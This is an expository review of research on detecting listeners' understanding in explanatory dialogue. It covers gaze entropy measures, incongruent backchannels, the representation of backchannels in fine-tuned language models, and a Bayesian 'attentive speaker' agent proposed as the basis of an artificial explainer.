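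A fair comparison would use the same conversations, the same four levels and only the explainees' reports. Researchers would hold out all conversations with one explainer at a time, and compare text alone, gaze alone and both together. They should remove the utterance after the label, because an artificial explainer must decide what to say before hearing the next utterance. Both teams have published code and data, so the comparison may not require new recordings. Even a good result might not carry over to other topics, because the classifier could learn which rules of *Deep Sea Adventure* people find difficult. Testing for this would require a second game.

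### Two kinds of gaze entropy

The two studies' gaze results also seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues report higher gaze entropy for understanding and partial understanding, whereas Li and colleagues find lower entropy when somebody judged the explainee to have understood. In Li and colleagues' study, the explainee's entropy averaged 0.376 bits around moments of understanding and 0.461 bits around the other moments.

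However, Li and colleagues measure something different. Their entropy depends only on how an explainee divides her time between the partner, the table and elsewhere. If *q*ₖ is the share of time spent looking at target *k*, then:

*H* = −Σ *q*ₖ log₂ *q*ₖ

For somebody who looks at the table 60 per cent of the time, at the partner 30 per cent and away 10 per cent, this gives:

*H* = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits

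For three targets, the value is highest, at 1.58 bits, when each gets the same share, and lowest, at 0, when the person looks at only one. The order of the glances does not affect it.

The measure that Wang and colleagues use depends heavily on order. Suppose a simplified model with only these three targets assigns a probability of 0.9 to a person continuing to look at the same place and 0.05 to a switch to each of the others. One explainee looks at the table for six seconds, then at the partner for three and away for one. Another spends the same total time on each target but changes target eight times. The table compares the two explainees, using one label per second and omitting the first.

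| Sequence (T = table, P = partner, A = away) | Duration-based entropy | Average surprisal under the model |
|---|---|---|
| T T T T T T P P P A | 1.30 bits | 1.08 bits |
| T P T T P T A T P T | 1.30 bits | 3.86 bits |

Researchers elsewhere use both kinds of measure together. For example, *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation* (2026) distinguishes static gaze entropy, which describes how widely gaze is spread over targets, from gaze transition entropy, which describes how unpredictably gaze shifts between them.

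The labels also differ. In the 2024 gaze study, the six most common were 37, 38, 40, 41, 42 and 45. All six have the middle direction, *d* = 5, under the formula for *g*, and differ only in depth. The label for an explainee's gaze may therefore change when she leans forward or moves her head, even if she looks steadily at the explainer. This can raise the model-based entropy while the duration-based entropy stays at 0. Wang and Buschmeier mention that nodding may affect their measurements. If explainees nod more when they understand, the nods alone could produce higher gaze entropy.

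Wang and colleagues' assumption that the middle direction is the explainer's face is also uncertain. In the 26 conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, explainees looked at the table about 57 per cent of the time around the labelled moments, and at the explainer about 34 per cent. For some explainees, the clustering algorithm may have picked out the table as the middle direction.

Most of the apparent conflict disappears if only significant differences are counted. Wang and colleagues found a significant difference in gaze entropy only between non-understanding and misunderstanding. Li and colleagues found a significant difference for explainers' judgements but not for explainees' own reports, and Wang and colleagues used only explainees' reports. Neither study therefore shows a reliable relation between an explainee's gaze entropy and whether she says she understood.

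### When explainer and explainee disagree

Li and colleagues found 135 pairs of judgements in which the explainer and the explainee had apparently commented on the same episode. The two chose the same level in only 58 pairs, or 43 per cent. In another 44 pairs, one person reported understanding and the other reported one of the three other levels.

Reducing the four levels to two raises agreement to 67 per cent. If the linked judgements have the same proportions as the full set, two people choosing independently would agree about half the time. Explainers therefore do better than chance, but they often disagree with their partners even after watching the video. This may be partly because the two comments refer to slightly different moments, and partly because explainees give positive backchannels without understanding.

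Gaze was more closely related to the explainers' judgements. The clearest sign was the explainer's own gaze. Explainers looked at the table 69 per cent of the time around moments when they judged that the explainee understood, and 58 per cent around the others. Perhaps explainers check their partner's face less when they believe that their partner understands. The explainee's gaze also differed significantly with the explainer's judgement, which would make sense if explainers use it as evidence. For the explainees' own reports, the differences went in the same direction, but none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Li and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the two sets of results, so gaze may be related to both the judgements and the reports.

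A classifier trained on explainers' judgements may learn to imitate how explainers interpret their partners, mistakes included. Explainees' reports are closer to what an artificial explainer needs, but they seem to be harder to predict from gaze. With only these reports as labels, the basic gaze measures gave a macro-F1 of .520, compared with about .49 for a coin toss.

This makes the result from German BERT more surprising. Using text and three weak cues, it matched explainees' reports 82 per cent of the time on four levels, while explainers who rewatched their own conversations matched the reports 43 per cent of the time. The two figures come from different selections of moments, and the explainers were not trained on the explainees' labels. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the classifier either used clues in the wording that explainers overlook or benefited from training on other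 parts of the same conversations.

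## Backchannels without understanding, and the design of an artificial explainer

When a listener says "yeah" without fully understanding, the A02 team calls it an incongruent backchannel. An artificial explainer that treated every "yeah" as a sign of understanding would overestimate how much its listener understood, so the team has looked for differences in how people produce these responses.

Türk, Lazarov and colleagues (2025) studied the voice in *Acoustic detection of false positive backchannels of understanding in explanations*. *When "yeah" means "not quite"* (Türk, Lazarov and colleagues, 2026) added head movements and cues from the surrounding discourse. It used 45 two-person conversations, the same number as in the published MUNDEX annotations, and found that a classifier could tell incongruent backchannels from congruent ones, which come from listeners who do understand. Incongruent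 backchannels typically came with more neutral head movements and a less lively voice, and the discourse cues strongly influenced the classification. Türk and colleagues suggest that listeners put less effort into incongruent backchannels.

One would expect less effort from a listener who knows she is lost and only wants the explainer to go on. A listener who has misunderstood a rule has no such reason to sound flat, so an artificial explainer might detect non-understanding this way but still miss misunderstandings. Separate results for each level of understanding would show whether this happens.

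It is also possible that the congruent backchannels are the unusual ones. Explainees commented on changes during video recall, so the moments they labelled as understanding probably include many at which something had just become clear. An "ah, okay!" at such a moment is likely to sound lively. A listener who has been following easily may say "mhm" as flatly as one who is lost, but the labels probably include few examples of this. A classifier trained on these labels could wrongly detect a lack of understanding during the easiest parts of an explanation.

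### Backchannels in language models

Language models are an obvious starting point for an artificial explainer, but they learn mostly from written text, which contains few backchannels. In *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training on conversations helps. They also studied fillers, such as "uh" and "um", which speakers use to hold their turn while they search for a word. According to TRR 318's *A02 Papers at ACL and EMNLP 2026* (2026), Yu Wang presented the work at ACL, one of the main conferences in computational linguistics.

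The team fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B on transcripts of English and Japanese conversations. They left out MUNDEX because it was too small and its annotations were less consistently formatted. They trained BERT to fill in hidden backchannels and fillers, and the other models to predict the next word. In a further test, they trained a version of GPT-2 to predict when the speaker would change.

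For each of the 15 most common backchannels and fillers in each language, Wang and colleagues collected the vectors (lists of numbers) with which a model represents its occurrences in context, and sorted them into clusters. If a model distinguishes a "yeah" that agrees from a "yeah" that hesitates, the vectors for "yeah" should form distinct groups. The silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are. For one occurrence, it is

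*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other vectors in the same cluster and *b* the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means that the clusters run into each other.

Fine-tuning generally raised the scores. When LLaMA-3 also received the utterances before and after each English expression, its average score rose from .18 to .30. The score for "yeah" rose from .21 to .39, while that for "uh" fell from .11 to .10. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps models represent the different uses of these words.

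The scores alone do not show that the clusters correspond to different uses. The English transcripts combine telephone conversations with a task in which one person directs another along a route on a map, so some clusters may only separate the two kinds of conversation. Listeners rely on context to tell whether "yeah" means agreement, yet the fine-tuned LLaMA-3 scored much higher on average (.58) when it received only the utterance containing the expression. Wang and colleagues suggest that information from neighbouring words dilutes the representation. A more direct test would be to have people label how each "yeah" is used and check whether the clusters match the labels.

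The evidence that fine-tuned models talk more like people is clearer. When LLaMA-3 continued English conversations, fine-tuning raised the share of backchannels and fillers among its words from 4 to 19 per cent. In one example, a speaker calls an election a choice of the lesser of two evils. The original model explained the expression, while the fine-tuned one continued the chat and included an "um". Fine-tuning would help an artificial explainer sound natural, but producing a suitable "uh-huh" is a different skill from noticing when someone else says "uh-huh" without understanding. Transcripts also leave out the flat voice and still head that Türk and colleagues found.

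Qian and Skantze (2026), in *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning*, do use sound. They trained a system to give similar vectors to a conversation and the recorded backchannel that followed it. For conversations it had not seen, their best version ranked the real backchannel among the top 10 per cent of candidates about half the time, but this fell to 40 per cent when it was given only one preceding turn instead of five. The result is consistent with the strong influence of discourse cues in A02's study, although a listener who does not understand can still produce a backchannel that suits the conversation.

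Video seems to be harder for machines than sound. *Do audio and visual tokenizers capture backchannels?* (2026) examines the programs that convert recordings into units a language model can process. Audio units captured backchannels fairly well, but a simple classifier could not pick them out from video units alone. Complete systems also struggle with visual cues. In *UUBench*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested nine talking avatars on 216 video clips, and all nine had negative average scores for how well they responded to needs that people conveyed through face, gaze, head movements or gestures.

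Sentence structure may be a slower sign of adaptation. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 50 MUNDEX conversations into eight phases and compared the complexity of the two speakers' sentences. On the study's combined score, the speakers converged in 76 per cent of conversations, compared with 48 per cent after the researchers shuffled the turns. Explainers' sentences became simpler on average, and the researchers suggest this was to make the rules easier to follow. It could also be because MUNDEX conversations end with the pair playing the game, when explainers have less need for long sentences. The study does not relate convergence to the explainees' reports, so an artificial explainer could not yet use convergence to judge understanding.

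### Acting on an uncertain signal

Even a fairly good detector of incongruent backchannels would often give false warnings. Suppose that 20 out of 100 backchannels are incongruent, and that a detector catches 14 of them but also flags 16 of the other 80. More than half of its 30 warnings would then be false. An explainer that re-explained a rule after every warning would soon become tiresome.

An alternative is to treat each signal as evidence that shifts a probability. Buschmeier and Kopp (2018), in *Communicative Listener Feedback in Human–Agent Interaction*, built an animated agent, the "attentive speaker", that works this way. It estimates whether the listener is in contact with the agent, perceives what it says, understands it, accepts it and agrees with it. Each of these five can be low, medium or high, and the agent assigns a probability to each level. After every short stretch of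 speech, it updates the probabilities using the listener's feedback and the context, such as how difficult the last utterance was. The next update starts from these new probabilities.

An invented example with only two states, understanding and not understanding, shows the arithmetic. The agent starts with a belief of .70 that the listener understands. She says "yeah". Suppose that listeners say this 80 per cent of the time when they understand and 50 per cent of the time when they don't. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

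(.70 × .8) / (.70 × .8 + .30 × .5) = .56 / .71 ≈ .79

The agent then registers that her voice was flat and her head still. Suppose that this accompanies 30 per cent of "yeahs" from listeners who understand and 60 per cent from those who don't:

(.79 × .3) / (.79 × .3 + .21 × .6) = .237 / .363 ≈ .65

The "yeah" has left the agent slightly less confident than before. If the agent continues with a belief above .75, repeats itself below .40 and asks in between, then it would have continued after the word alone, but now it asks. The percentages must suit the listener, though. If a listener's voice is always flat, the two percentages would be about the same, and the belief should stay at .79.

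Buschmeier and Kopp's agent can adapt while speaking by adding information or repeating its last few words. At the end of a longer unit, it decides whether to repeat the whole thing. If its estimate of the listener's understanding has stayed too low for a while, it can also invite feedback by pausing, looking at the listener or saying "okay?".

The model cannot detect misunderstanding, because it estimates the listener's own view of her understanding, which it assumes to be definite. If she wrongly believes that she has grasped a rule, even an agent that estimated her view perfectly would conclude that her understanding was high. To discover the mistake, the agent would have to ask her to apply the rule or watch her play.

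### How people responded to the attentive speaker

Buschmeier and Kopp tested the agent with 36 people, mostly young adults, from Bielefeld's student population. The agent described appointments and changes to a calendar, which participants later had to write down from memory. Participants could not speak freely to the agent but were told they could give feedback. Twelve people interacted with the attentive speaker and twelve with each of two simpler agents that ignored feedback. The table shows the median number of feedback signals per presentation of a unit, not counting answers to the agent's questions.

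| Agent | What it did after each unit | Median feedback signals |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive speaker | Continued, repeated or asked, depending on its belief | 1.93 |
| Always asking | Asked whether to repeat or continue | 0.41 |
| Non-adaptive | Continued | 0.56 |

People gave the attentive speaker far more feedback, and the statistical evidence for this was very strong. Its invitations explain only part of the difference, because 46 per cent of the signals came without one. This was about 0.91 unprompted signals per presentation, which Buschmeier and Kopp put at 9.1 times the rate for the agent that always asked. Their ratio is too high because it uses a mean of 0.1 for that agent. With a median of 0.41, the mean must be at least 0.2, so the ratio is at most 4.5.

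Participants gave the two simpler agents little feedback from early on, probably because they noticed that it had no effect. This matters for A02 because its recordings show people talking to other people. Someone talking to an unresponsive machine may stop nodding altogether, which would leave even a very good classifier with little to interpret.

Participants also rated the attentive speaker higher than both other agents at telling whether they had understood and at helping them with difficulties. Its ratings for being attentive and adapting to their needs were not clearly higher than those of the agent that always asked. Buschmeier and Kopp (2019) add that the attentive speaker communicated more efficiently than that agent. The non-adaptive agent was even more efficient, but participants found it less helpful and cooperative.

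These ratings show how people perceived the agent, not whether its beliefs were accurate. The attentive speaker also differed from the others in several ways. It invited feedback, repeated things on its own initiative and asked questions only when unsure. A fourth agent could have done the same things on a schedule copied from another participant's session. If people had rated it just as highly, the benefit would have come from the extra repetition and attention rather than from interpreting feedback.

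More importantly for A02, the agent did not perceive the feedback itself. In this Wizard-of-Oz set-up, a hidden human operator watched the participant and entered the function of each signal, whether it was positive or negative, whether it was vocal or visual, and where the participant was looking. The agent then interpreted these entries and chose its response on its own.

### The system planned for the second phase

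A02's second phase is meant to automate the operator's job as well. Paderborn University describes a system that will monitor combinations of signals for moments when the explainee does or doesn't understand, reason about those moments, and adapt its explanatory strategy. The team plans to develop the system with MUNDEX, using the different perspectives on each explainee's understanding, and then assess how useful it is for explainable AI that adjusts to its user.

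The plan builds on a 2024 workshop paper that TRR 318 lists among A02's publications. In *Towards a Computational Architecture for Co-Constructive Explainable Systems*, Buschmeier and eleven colleagues from several projects proposed an architecture for systems that develop an explanation together with the user.

By late 2026, A02 had a corpus, classifiers and fine-tuned language models, which are some of the parts needed for such a system. Its publication list does not appear to include a user test of a complete system that monitors a person, reasons about their understanding and adapts its explanation. The closest test with users is still the 2018 study, which predates the project and relied on a human operator.

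Connecting the classifiers to a belief model would require reliable probabilities as well as high accuracy. When a classifier gives a 90 per cent chance that the explainee understands, she should understand in about nine out of ten such cases. Scores such as macro-F1 do not measure this, because they depend only on whether the chosen labels are right. An overconfident classifier could push the agent's belief that the explainee understands so high that later signs of trouble would barely change it.

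A useful first trial would compare two versions of the same explainer, one with a human operator and one with automatic classifiers, by testing whether people can play the game afterwards. If people learned equally well from both, automatic monitoring would be good enough for this task. If they learned less from the automatic version, the operator's entries would show which signals the classifiers had missed.
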